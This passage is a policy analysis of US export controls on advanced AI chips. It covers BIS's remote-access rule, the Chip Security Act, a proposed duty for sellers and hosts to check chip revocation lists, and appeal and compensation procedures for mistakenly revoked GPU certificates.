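**Notices.** A supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that BIS must authorise restricted access before the data center starts providing it, and that the recipient must follow BIS's customer-screening guidance. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this notice must be in writing.

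BIS treats switching chips to a restricted use as a new transfer, even if the chips never move. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies whether or not the current holder was a party to the original export, so it also binds an operator that bought its servers third-hand.

**Existing services.** A data center that already gave restricted companies a "significant" amount of computing power has 90 days to get a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that the operator must hold the licence by then, not merely have applied. The rule does not define "significant". According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS probably means the 12 million threshold.

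The rule deals with diversion more directly by requiring a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, provided the supplier reports each transaction to BIS the following month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except in transactions among preapproved companies. These requirements would have covered Megaspeed's purchases in Singapore and Malaysia.

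BIS's authority over rented computing power is open to challenge. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale adds that BIS had backed a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A duty to check chips when they are sold would be easier to defend, because export law has always covered sales of hardware across borders.

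### Nothing about which chips

None of these checks identifies individual chips. BIS's summary and the law firms' accounts describe questions about customers, owners and total computing power, but mention no serial numbers, certificates or attestation. If the hypothetical operator had sent 400 of its 1,600 chips elsewhere, its records on its remaining customers could still be in order. A data center running on smuggled GPUs could also pass its next supplier's checks, as long as it rented them to acceptable customers.

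The monthly reports also do not identify individual chips. National Law Review (2026) lists their contents as the parties and their parents, the destination, any further end users, the export classification, the product name and stock number, the TPP, the quantity and the date. A stock number is the same for every unit of a product, so if 400 H100s went missing from a shipment of 1,600, the report would not help in deciding which certificates to revoke.

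The rule even removes a source of such records by abolishing the Data Center Validated End User authorisation, which required its holders to keep inventory logs.

BIS could close most of this gap with little extra work by adding serial numbers to the monthly reports, since server builders already record them. It could also require the written notice to list the machines it covers, so that each later buyer could compare it with the hardware. BIS can also attach conditions to export licences. Its January 2026 rule on H200-class chips for China requires the buyer to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register (2026)). BIS could also require the buyer to check the chips' certificates at set intervals.

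### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* summarises the committee version's main provisions. The Commerce Department would have to require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. Manufacturers would have to report credible information that a chip may have been diverted. Commerce would also study further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorised transfer.

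None of these is a power to disable chips, though the study of further safeguards would be an obvious place to propose a kill switch again.

The bill has since become part of the annual defense authorization bill. The Senate's version contained it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put it in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released that text, and both chambers still had to pass it before the president could sign it. Eastland's sources say the bill had changed little. She describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, which would allow more ways to comply than location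 tracking alone.

The choice between location checks and inventory monitoring matters for revocation. A location check has to identify the chip that responds, or a holder could have a lawful chip respond in place of a smuggled one. Inventory monitoring could mean signed reports from each chip or just a spreadsheet. If Commerce required signed reports, manufacturers would have a current record linking each exported chip to its certificate, which investigators now have to piece together from invoices and production files.

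The reporting duty would also weaken a manufacturer's reason for staying silent. If NVIDIA already had to tell Commerce that it believed a chip had been diverted, publishing a dated revocation would add little legal risk. But the bill, as summarised, would not require NVIDIA to revoke the chip's certificate, so a marketplace that checked the chip after the report would still find the certificate valid if NVIDIA had left it in place.

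### The law that makes drug wholesalers check

One US statute does require sellers to check an item's identity before reselling it. Congress passed the Drug Supply Chain Security Act in 2013 to keep counterfeit, stolen and diverted medicines out of pharmacies. Manufacturers must label every package of prescription medicine with a code that gives the product, serial number, lot and expiry date. When a pharmacy returns an unopened package to a wholesaler, the wholesaler must verify the code before reselling the package.

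The check works like this:

1. The wholesaler scans the code and sends it to the manufacturer.
2. The manufacturer looks up whether it assigned that code, and must generally answer within 24 hours.
3. If the code doesn't match, or the manufacturer has reason to believe that the package is illegitimate, it must tell the wholesaler.
4. The wholesaler sets a suspect package aside and investigates. If the evidence shows that it is illegitimate, the wholesaler must keep it off the market and notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its trading partners.

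The statute counts diverted products as illegitimate. Its two categories, suspect and illegitimate, resemble a certificate hold and a revocation. Pharmacies have a lighter duty. They must check codes only when they already suspect a product, and then only on three packages or 10 percent of them, whichever is greater.

The wholesalers' duty was due to start in November 2019, but wholesalers said that nobody had tested the systems at the volume of real returns, and the FDA repeatedly delayed enforcement. It eventually gave wholesalers that had begun connecting their systems an exemption until August 2025, nearly 12 years after the law passed. It exempted larger pharmacies until November 2025 and pharmacies with 25 or fewer full-time employees until 27 November 2026.

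Chips would be easier to check than drugs in some ways. There are far fewer of them, only a handful of companies make them, and NVIDIA already runs a service that answers queries about certificates. A chip can also prove its identity, whereas a barcode is easy to copy. But a timetable like the drug law's would be too slow. AI chips stay useful for perhaps five years, so a duty that took 12 years to arrive would miss two generations of hardware.

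Drug companies also had their own reasons to comply with the drug law, since manufacturers lose sales to counterfeits and wholesalers don't want to be known for selling fake cancer drugs. Hosts have less incentive to check for diverted GPUs, which work as well as any others and earn them the same commission.

### What a duty to check chips would need

The drug law suggests a rough design for a chip duty, though several of its answers would have to change.

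| | Drug law | A possible chip duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks | Wholesalers always, pharmacies on suspicion | Anyone who sells covered chips or rents out their use |
| When | Before reselling a returned package | Before a sale, at installation, and at intervals while hosting |
| Against what | The manufacturer's record of codes it assigned | The manufacturer's current revocation list |
| After a bad answer | Set aside, investigate, notify | No new sale or rental, inquire, notify BIS if unexplained |
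| After no answer | Keep the package until an answer comes | Retry, and postpone the sale or new rental |

The duty to check should fall on sellers and hosts, because a customer who rents a GPU often sees only what the host's driver shows. A colocation site can't log in to its tenants' machines, so the law could let it rely on signed results that tenants supply under their leases, preferably verified by a third party.

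Exempting small firms from this duty would be a mistake, though it was reasonable for pharmacies. Gray-market brokers are often small, and smugglers could stay under a threshold based on chip count by splitting their stock. A duty that began at 758 H100s, which is in effect the threshold in section 744.24, would not cover the 100 diverted chips on the marketplace.

Chips can sit in boxes for weeks, and they can't sign anything without power. A reseller would therefore need to look up a boxed server by the serial number on its label, using an index that the manufacturer keeps. Labels can be swapped, so whoever installs the server should repeat the check with a signed nonce before paying the balance. A host should then check again at least monthly to catch revocations issued after installation. Customers can ask for daily checks in their contracts.

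A duty to check a manufacturer's list of revoked chips works only if the entries mean the same thing to everyone. NVIDIA, AMD and other makers would need a common reason code for diversion, separate from the one for leaked keys, and a limit on how old a copy of the list can be. A downloaded list is better than an online query, which would show the manufacturer every chip its customers' competitors are trading. BIS could announce the lists in the Federal Register and explain there what an entry means, which would give a company's file some of the legal weight it now lacks. The duty should exclude older chips, such as the A100, that may have no certificate anyone can usefully revoke.

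**Safe harbor.** Without legal protection, a host that checks takes on more risk than one that doesn't. The law could presume that a seller or host with a clean, dated result on file does not know of any diversion. Manufacturers sign their lists, so the file would be good evidence that the check took place. The presumption should not hold when there are other red flags. Otherwise a company could buy from an obvious front, check chips that nobody had yet reported, and use the clean result as a defense.

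The law should also protect a host from damages claims over a refusal if it relied on a wrong entry in good faith and gave the tenant a chance to respond. This would make refusals more common and shift the losses from mistakes onto the operator of the 20 wrongly revoked chips. Those losses would be smaller if the law let running jobs finish and barred only new sales and rentals.

BIS could impose some of these duties without Congress by reusing its method for silent data centers. A short addition to the EAR could make a revocation for diversion a red flag, so that a supplier or host would be presumed to know of the diversion unless it resolved the doubt. Combined with General Prohibition Ten, this would give suppliers and hosts a reason to refuse a chip with a clear revocation entry. The addition would also need a second sentence requiring them to check for revocations, because the presumption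 would not cover those who deliberately avoid looking.

Under either version, foreign hosts would comply mainly because they need more American chips. A cloud provider in Malaysia that wants next year's GPUs has a strong reason to keep a clean record of checks, and its supplier has a reason to ask for that record. These reasons don't apply to a reseller in Shenzhen that already deals in banned chips.

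## Wrongly revoked chips: appeal, reinstatement and compensation

A legal duty to refuse revoked chips would increase the losses from mistaken revocations, like those of the hypothetical operator's 20 lawful chips. No manufacturer has published a way to appeal a mistaken revocation. The closest guides to the operator's options are the remedies available to companies on trade blacklists and to customers whose suppliers have cut them off.

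### Four kinds of mistake

| Mistake | How it happens | What would reveal it | What the holder needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong chip | Someone swaps labels between servers, or a clerk mistypes a serial number | The chip signs a nonce in the place where it belongs | Removal from the list |
| Wrong fact | An investigator takes a lawful move, a repair or a long silence for diversion | Shipping papers, a repair record or an export licence | Removal from the list |
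| Wrong scope | The manufacturer revokes a whole order because part of it went missing | A signed inventory of the chips that stayed | Removal of those chips only |
| Wrong person | Somebody diverted the chip, and the present holder later bought it in good faith | The contract, the price and the seller's answers at the time | Permission to go on using the chip, or the purchase price back |

A wrong-chip mistake does double damage, because the smuggled chip that investigators meant to revoke keeps its valid certificate.

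The innocent buyer of a diverted chip has the hardest case, because the revocation entry is accurate. Once the buyer learns of the diversion, General Prohibition Ten also forbids them to use, sell or repair the chip, though the EAR let anyone report such a violation and ask BIS for permission to keep handling the item. BIS gave some reassurance in guidance of 31 May 2026. Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that operators of genuine data centers who otherwise follow the EAR need not stop using, storing or servicing their advanced chips, "pending further notice". But BIS was answering questions about which shipments need a licence, so an operator who knew that particular chips had been smuggled could hardly rely on the guidance.

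### A repair that made sound GPUs fail

One of NVIDIA's own repairs has already been mistaken for a possible security problem. Some Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) develop a fault in one of the channels to their high-bandwidth memory. According to an NVIDIA advisory, the company's diagnostic tool can permanently switch off the bad channel by blowing fuses, so the customer doesn't have to return a GPU that still works. The repair changes the physical measurements that the GPU reports during attestation. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 do not recognise the new values as legitimate, so a repaired GPU can fail attestation with a measurement mismatch error.

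NVIDIA lists five affected driver versions and tells customers to upgrade. It says the failures do not indicate a security vulnerability. Customers who see a failure before upgrading can show the advisory to their security teams.

No one lost a certificate over this, because failing a measurement check does not in itself revoke a certificate. But if a manufacturer had automatically revoked every GPU whose measurements changed unexpectedly, it would have revoked GPUs that it had itself repaired. An investigator looking for diversion can also mistake a repair for diversion, and has less information than the manufacturer. If a repairer moves a processor board to another server, the chip turns up under a new serial number, and perhaps in another city, just as a smuggled chip would.

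### When a third of the flagged chips are innocent

If diversion is rare, even a good test wrongly flags many chips. Suppose that 10,000 of 1,000,000 chips have been diverted, and that a test catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. It flags 9,000 diverted chips and 4,950 of the 990,000 others, so about 35 percent of the 13,950 flagged chips were never diverted.

The result depends heavily on what share of the tested chips were diverted. The table shows the same test applied to a million chips each time.

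| Share of chips diverted | Diverted chips flagged | Honest chips flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 900 | 4,995 | 85% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 4,950 | 35% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 4,500 | 5% |

An alarm is therefore stronger statistical evidence of diversion in some countries than in others. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its November rule that the five countries for which it now requires licences, including Malaysia, present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. But a high local rate of diversion does not show that a particular Malaysian operator is guilty, and the test still flags about 4,500 undiverted chips in every million.

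Catching more diverted chips would barely reduce the share of flagged chips that were never diverted. If the test caught 99 percent of diverted chips instead of 90, that share would fall only from 35 percent to 33. If the test wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of legitimate chips instead of 0.5, it would fall to 10 percent.

A second test helps more. If investigators checked every flagged chip again with an equally accurate method, about 25 honest chips and 8,100 diverted ones would fail both tests, so 0.3 percent of the chips that failed both would be honest. But 1,900 diverted chips would escape instead of 1,000. The two tests must also make unrelated mistakes. Two inspectors who read the same swapped label, for example, would both be wrong.

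### Why strict enforcement raises the cost

Suppose the operator rents out all its chips around the clock at $2.15 an hour, so each earns $51.60 a day. The cost of the 20 mistaken revocations depends on how the customers behave.

| What customers do | Chips left idle | Loss per day | Loss in 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few check, and the operator moves refused chips to other customers | None | About $0 | About $0 |
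| All check, and refuse only the revoked chips | 20 | $1,032 | $31,000 |
| All check, and refuse any server containing a revoked chip | Up to 160 | Up to $8,256 | Up to $248,000 |

If the chips needed expiring licences, they could not do the operator's own work either.

Stricter enforcement also makes a correct revocation more useful, so it may seem that the two effects cancel out. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged chip was diverted, *B* the benefit of revoking a diverted chip and *C* the cost of revoking an honest one. Revoking does more good than harm if

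*p × B > (1 − p) × C*

When 35 percent of flags are wrong, *B* has to exceed about 0.55 × *C*. Checks by hosts and customers raise *C* for every operator that deals openly with them, but raise *B* only for diverted chips whose holders need those hosts and customers. As checking spreads, a manufacturer should therefore want better evidence before revoking a chip.

### Appeals within BIS

BIS's appeal procedures would not apply if NVIDIA revoked a certificate on its own initiative. They would matter if BIS had ordered the revocation or blacklisted the operator, and they show how quickly the US government corrects its own export decisions.

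A company on the Entity List can ask to be removed by the committee that listed it. BIS says that the committee has 30 calendar days from receiving the request to decide, but BIS reviews each request first, with no stated time limit. The licence requirements stay in force until the committee unanimously approves the removal and the Federal Register publishes it. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, an agency that disagrees with the outcome can take the matter to higher committees and finally to the president. The company cannot, because the committee's decision on its request is final and can't be challenged through BIS's ordinary appeal procedure.

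The tightest deadlines apply to temporary denial orders, which BIS can issue without a hearing for up to 180 days. According to the eCFR's *§ 766.24 Temporary denials*, BIS must define in the order the violation it is meant to prevent and explain why it did not hold a hearing first. If the company appeals, BIS has seven days to reply, an administrative law judge has 10 working days to make a recommendation, and the Under Secretary who heads BIS has five more working days to decide. The order stays in force during the appeal.

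BIS's *Part 756* lets "any person directly and adversely affected" by most other BIS decisions appeal to the Under Secretary within 45 days. The Under Secretary must give reasons but need only decide "within a reasonable time". If BIS ever ordered a manufacturer to revoke certificates, an operator could probably appeal this way, even though the order was addressed to the manufacturer. The order would stay in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary separately agreed to suspend it.

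An appeal can achieve little once an order has expired, as a recent case shows. In August 2022, BIS issued a temporary denial order against Hans De Geetere, a Belgian businessman, and his company, accusing him of acquiring goods under false pretenses for prohibited buyers. The order expired in February 2023. He appealed in February 2026, citing new evidence from the Belgian government. The Federal Register's *In the Matter of* (2026) records that the judge's office could not process the appeal until late spring because its parent department had run out of funding. The final decision came after 104 days instead of the intended three weeks.

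The judge recommended dismissal because there was no longer an order to overturn, so he did not consider whether BIS had been right. He added that even if BIS had made a mistake, he could not order it to pay costs, delete the record or publish a correction. An operator whose 180-day suspension had ended would want those remedies, since customers may remember the accusation.

Removal from a sanctions list can take even longer. In mid-2026 the US Treasury lifted Russia-related sanctions on four Indian engineering companies that had been listed for nearly two years, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts sanctions on four Indian companies linked to Russia-related measures*.

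### Blacklisted companies in court

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's decisions from the statute under which courts normally review federal agencies. This leaves challengers largely with constitutional arguments, mainly under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

In the leading case, Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon, and in 2012 the president ordered it to sell them on national security grounds. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2014) puts the company's loss at about $6 million. According to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the order had deprived Ralls of property without due process. Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs (2014), says the court required the government at least to tell the company what it planned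 to do, show it the evidence and let it rebut it. The government could still withhold classified material.

In August 2026 the same court applied similar reasoning to a blacklist. The Pentagon had named Hesai, a Shanghai company that makes laser sensors, as a Chinese military company in January 2024. Global Times' *Hesai wins a legal challenge to DOD's 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026), a Chinese state media article relaying the company's statement, reports that the judges found a violation because Hesai had received no advance notice, no evidence and no chance to respond. They held that a listing affects protected interests because it both harms a company's reputation and automatically deprives it of certain government contracts and funds. An entry on a revocation list would be much more like such a listing if the law required every host to refuse the chip. A government that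 makes refusal compulsory should therefore expect courts to require a hearing.

Despite its victory, Hesai remains on the list while the Pentagon reconsiders the designation, as Clough (2026) also reports in *Hesai Deprived Due Process Over DOD List, DC Circ. Says*. Four days earlier, the drone maker DJI had won a narrower ruling because the public record gave no reason for one of the Pentagon's findings. RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Forced Back Into Court Over Secret Evidence* (2026), a tabloid's account of the court papers, reports that the judges rejected DJI's due-process claim. The Pentagon listed DJI in October 2022 and the company sued two years later, according to Mahmud (2026) in *US court orders review of Pentagon decision to blacklist Chinese drone maker*. The ruling came nearly four years after the listing, a period equal to most of an AI chip's useful life.

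Due process also restrains only governments, so an operator could not bring this kind of claim if NVIDIA revoked a chip without any official pressure. A foreign operator with no property or presence in the United States probably could not bring one either.

A takings claim, which asks the government to pay for property it has taken for public use, looks even less promising. The operator keeps the chips and can still compute with them, and courts seldom treat a loss of customers as a taking. Another obstacle is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld the president's cancellation of court-ordered claims on Iranian assets, partly because the claimants had obtained those claims under licences that the government could revoke. *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) lists that case as one in which the conditional nature of the property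 affected the takings analysis. A chip exported under a licence that allowed for revocation would be similarly conditional.

### Alegeus against DigiCert

Contract law has produced the fastest results. In July 2024 the certificate authority DigiCert found that it had left an underscore out of a code used to check who controls a website. Industry rules gave it 24 hours to revoke the affected certificates. The error affected 83,267 certificates and 6,807 customers, according to heise online's *DigiCert*.

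One customer, Alegeus Technologies, runs benefits portals for American employers. It sued in Utah and asked for a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that preserves the situation until a court can hear both sides properly. According to CA/B Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a presentation to the industry body that sets the revocation rules, the court granted it about 20 hours after the revocation notice went out. The presentation sets out the four things that a customer has to show, and the arguments in this case:

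1. **Irreparable harm.** Alegeus said that people would lose access to their healthcare accounts, and that it would face penalties, lawsuits and damage to its reputation that nobody could easily calculate.
2. **Likely success.** It argued that DigiCert had promised valid certificates and had broken that promise by validating them improperly. The presentation replies that the court had not received all the contract documents, and that the industry's rules require customers to accept immediate revocation.
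3. **The balance of hardship.** Alegeus said that a delay would do DigiCert no harm, and that DigiCert had caused the problem.
4. **The public interest.** It said that millions of consumers would suffer, and that seven days made little difference. The counterargument is that the public also benefits from certificates it can trust.

Alegeus settled for a delay of up to seven days, and the court never ruled on the contract. The temporary order shows only that the judge thought the claim plausible enough to pause the revocation, although heise online wrote that the court had considered the revocation a breach.

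Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, the company's incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, says that DigiCert sent notices by email, telephone, status page and its customer portal. Some customers took the email for phishing, others said they never received it, and many did not see it in time. After talks with browser makers, DigiCert allowed delays for exceptional hardship. DigiCert (2024) asked each customer for an account number, the circumstances and a completion date, and said it would revoke the certificates of anyone who did not reply. So many customers replied that staff could not separate the serious cases from the ordinary ones, so the company postponed nearly all revocations. It revoked the last website certificates after five days.

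One participant in the discussion argued the opposite, that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told customers afterwards. That might be right for a certificate that a thief could be using, but revoking a chip suspected of diversion without notice would mainly surprise lawful operators.

Another participant quoted DigiCert's standard customer agreement, which lets it revoke a certificate without notice if it "reasonably believes" that one of several conditions applies. These include the customer appearing on a government list of prohibited parties or operating from a prohibited destination. A chip manufacturer could copy this wording almost unchanged. An operator that had agreed to it could then win a contract claim over a mistaken revocation only by showing that the manufacturer had no good grounds for it.

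### Nayara Energy against Microsoft

On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy's refinery at Vadinar in India. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 percent of Nayara. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email and cloud services. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data despite holding fully paid licences (Thyagarajan, 2025, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). It asked the Delhi High Court for urgent relief, arguing that the suspension had no basis in Indian law or in its contract.

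The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Two days later it learned that Microsoft had restored the services, and it let Nayara withdraw the case while keeping the right to return to court. The judge did not rule on who was right, although the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* reports Nayara's claim that the court had decided "in favour of Nayara Energy". Microsoft did not publicly explain why it changed its mind.

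S&P Global quotes Nayara's complaint that Microsoft had relied "solely" on its own interpretation of the sanctions. A foreign operator could make the same complaint if NVIDIA revoked chips based on its own reading of US export rules. The operator could also go to a local court, at least where NVIDIA has a subsidiary. But Nayara has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity, so Microsoft had unusually strong reasons to settle quickly. A cloud company with 1,200 GPUs would have less leverage. A judge in Delhi could also order NVIDIA to restore a certificate that the US government had ordered it to revoke, and NVIDIA would have to disobey one of them.

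A court can restore an email account quickly, but many separate verifiers and hosts refuse a revoked chip. Alegeus also asked the court to stop a revocation before it happened. An operator who first learns of a revocation from customer complaints has to ask for an order to undo it, which is harder to get.

### A procedure for chips

These cases suggest a procedure that a manufacturer could write into its sales contracts, or a government into an export licence:

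1. **Grounds.** Whoever reports a chip states how they traced its certificate and what kind of evidence shows diversion. A single failed location check is not enough.
2. **Hold and notice.** The manufacturer places the certificate on hold and notifies the holder the same day, with all the evidence that it can lawfully share. It also tells every known seller, since it may not know who has the chip now.
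3. **Answer.** The holder has 10 working days to reply. The chip can sign a nonce in front of an inspector, and the holder can produce repair and shipping records.
4. **Decision.** Someone other than the accuser decides within another 10 working days and gives reasons.
5. **Lapse.** If the deadline passes without a decision, the hold ends. The accuser can ask for another hold only with new evidence.
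6. **Outcome.** The manufacturer either revokes the certificate permanently or lifts the hold and publishes a signed correction.

A hold does harm, since NVIDIA's verifiers reject suspended chips by default. But notice without a hold would let a guilty holder sell the chips to an innocent buyer first. Keeping the hold in force during the appeal, as BIS does with its orders, also removes a guilty holder's reason to drag out the case.

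The automatic lapse gives the deadline force. De Geetere's judge also had 10 working days, but BIS lost nothing when the process took months. Investigators will object, correctly, that a lapse would sometimes free smuggled chips because their office was busy or a foreign government was slow to reply. Renewal with fresh evidence would cover most such cases. The lapse would also discourage manufacturers from suspending whole batches that they had no staff to examine. DigiCert's experience suggests that thousands of simultaneous appeals would overwhelm any case-by-case review.

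An independent appeal is harder to arrange than a fast one. The Entity List committee reviews its own decisions, and the judge in a denial-order appeal only makes a recommendation to the head of BIS. For chips, commercial arbitrators could hear appeals against a manufacturer's own revocations under the sales contract, with a technical expert to examine signatures and serial numbers. Appeals against government orders based on classified evidence would need a judge with clearance to read it.

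Reinstatement is technically easy only if the manufacturer put the certificate on hold. The standard for revocation lists treats every other kind of revocation as permanent, so the manufacturer would have to issue a new certificate to correct a mistake. The chip can keep its old key unless the certificate was revoked over a suspected leak, in which case it needs a new key as well. If NVIDIA's GPUs keep their certificates in write-protected memory, as the BlueField-3 does, the driver would continue to present the old certificate, and every verifier would have to be updated to look for the replacement. A manufacturer that permanently revoked a certificate before investigating might have to take the chip back to the factory.

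The correction also has to reach everyone who saw the accusation. In the earlier worked example, outdated information could stay in use for 68 days. The operator of a wrongly suspended chip, unlike the holder of a smuggled one, wants the news to spread. The operator can fetch a fresh signed answer of "good" and give it to each customer, if verifiers accept answers delivered that way. Private blocklists are harder to correct. A marketplace that banned the operator, or passed the warning on to other marketplaces, may never check the manufacturer's list again unless its agreement requires it to.

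### Who should pay

One argument for compensation is fairness. Export controls serve the whole public, and an operator that did nothing wrong should not bear the cost of enforcing them. Compensation also encourages accuracy, since a manufacturer or agency that loses nothing by revoking 1,600 chips to catch 400 has little reason to search for the right ones. Foreign buyers might also accept a power to revoke more readily if whoever wrongly revoked a chip had to pay for the mistake.

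However, the manufacturer already has reasons to avoid revoking chips, and liability would add another. A front company might exploit a clerical error to get its chips reinstated and collect a payment. Some mistakes also probably don't deserve compensation. Police don't normally owe damages for an arrest on good evidence that turns out to be misleading, and a short hold on a chip, made on reasonable grounds, is similar.

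American law leans this way. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded a court to freeze the assets of a cryptocurrency company, DEBT Box, without hearing from the company first. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) reports that the agency's application contained several material misstatements. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024), the judge found that the agency had acted in bad faith and made it pay part of the defendants' legal fees. Fee awards like this are rare, and an honest mistake would not have led to one.

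A workable compromise would be to pay nothing for a hold that the manufacturer resolves on time, and a fixed daily rate for every chip after the deadline or after an unjustified permanent revocation. The rate could follow the market rent, so that nobody has to prove lost profits. Liability could then depend on the cause:

- The manufacturer pays if it matched the wrong serial number or revoked more chips than the evidence supported.
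- The government pays if it ordered the revocation on evidence that proves wrong.
- The operator bears its own loss if it ignored the notice or failed to record a repair.
- The innocent buyer recovers from the seller, who may have vanished.

Insurance or a shared fund could compensate buyers whose seller has vanished, and cover losses that nobody caused through carelessness. The fund need not be large. If all 4,950 legitimate chips in the base-rate example stood idle for 30 days at $51.60 a day, the losses would total about $7.7 million, or less than $8 for each of the million chips. Even if every mistake also disabled the other seven chips in its server, a levy of about $61 a chip, or 0.25 percent of an assumed $25,000 price, would cover the losses. A levy would make careful manufacturers subsidise careless ones, unless the fund could reclaim its payments from whoever made the mistake.
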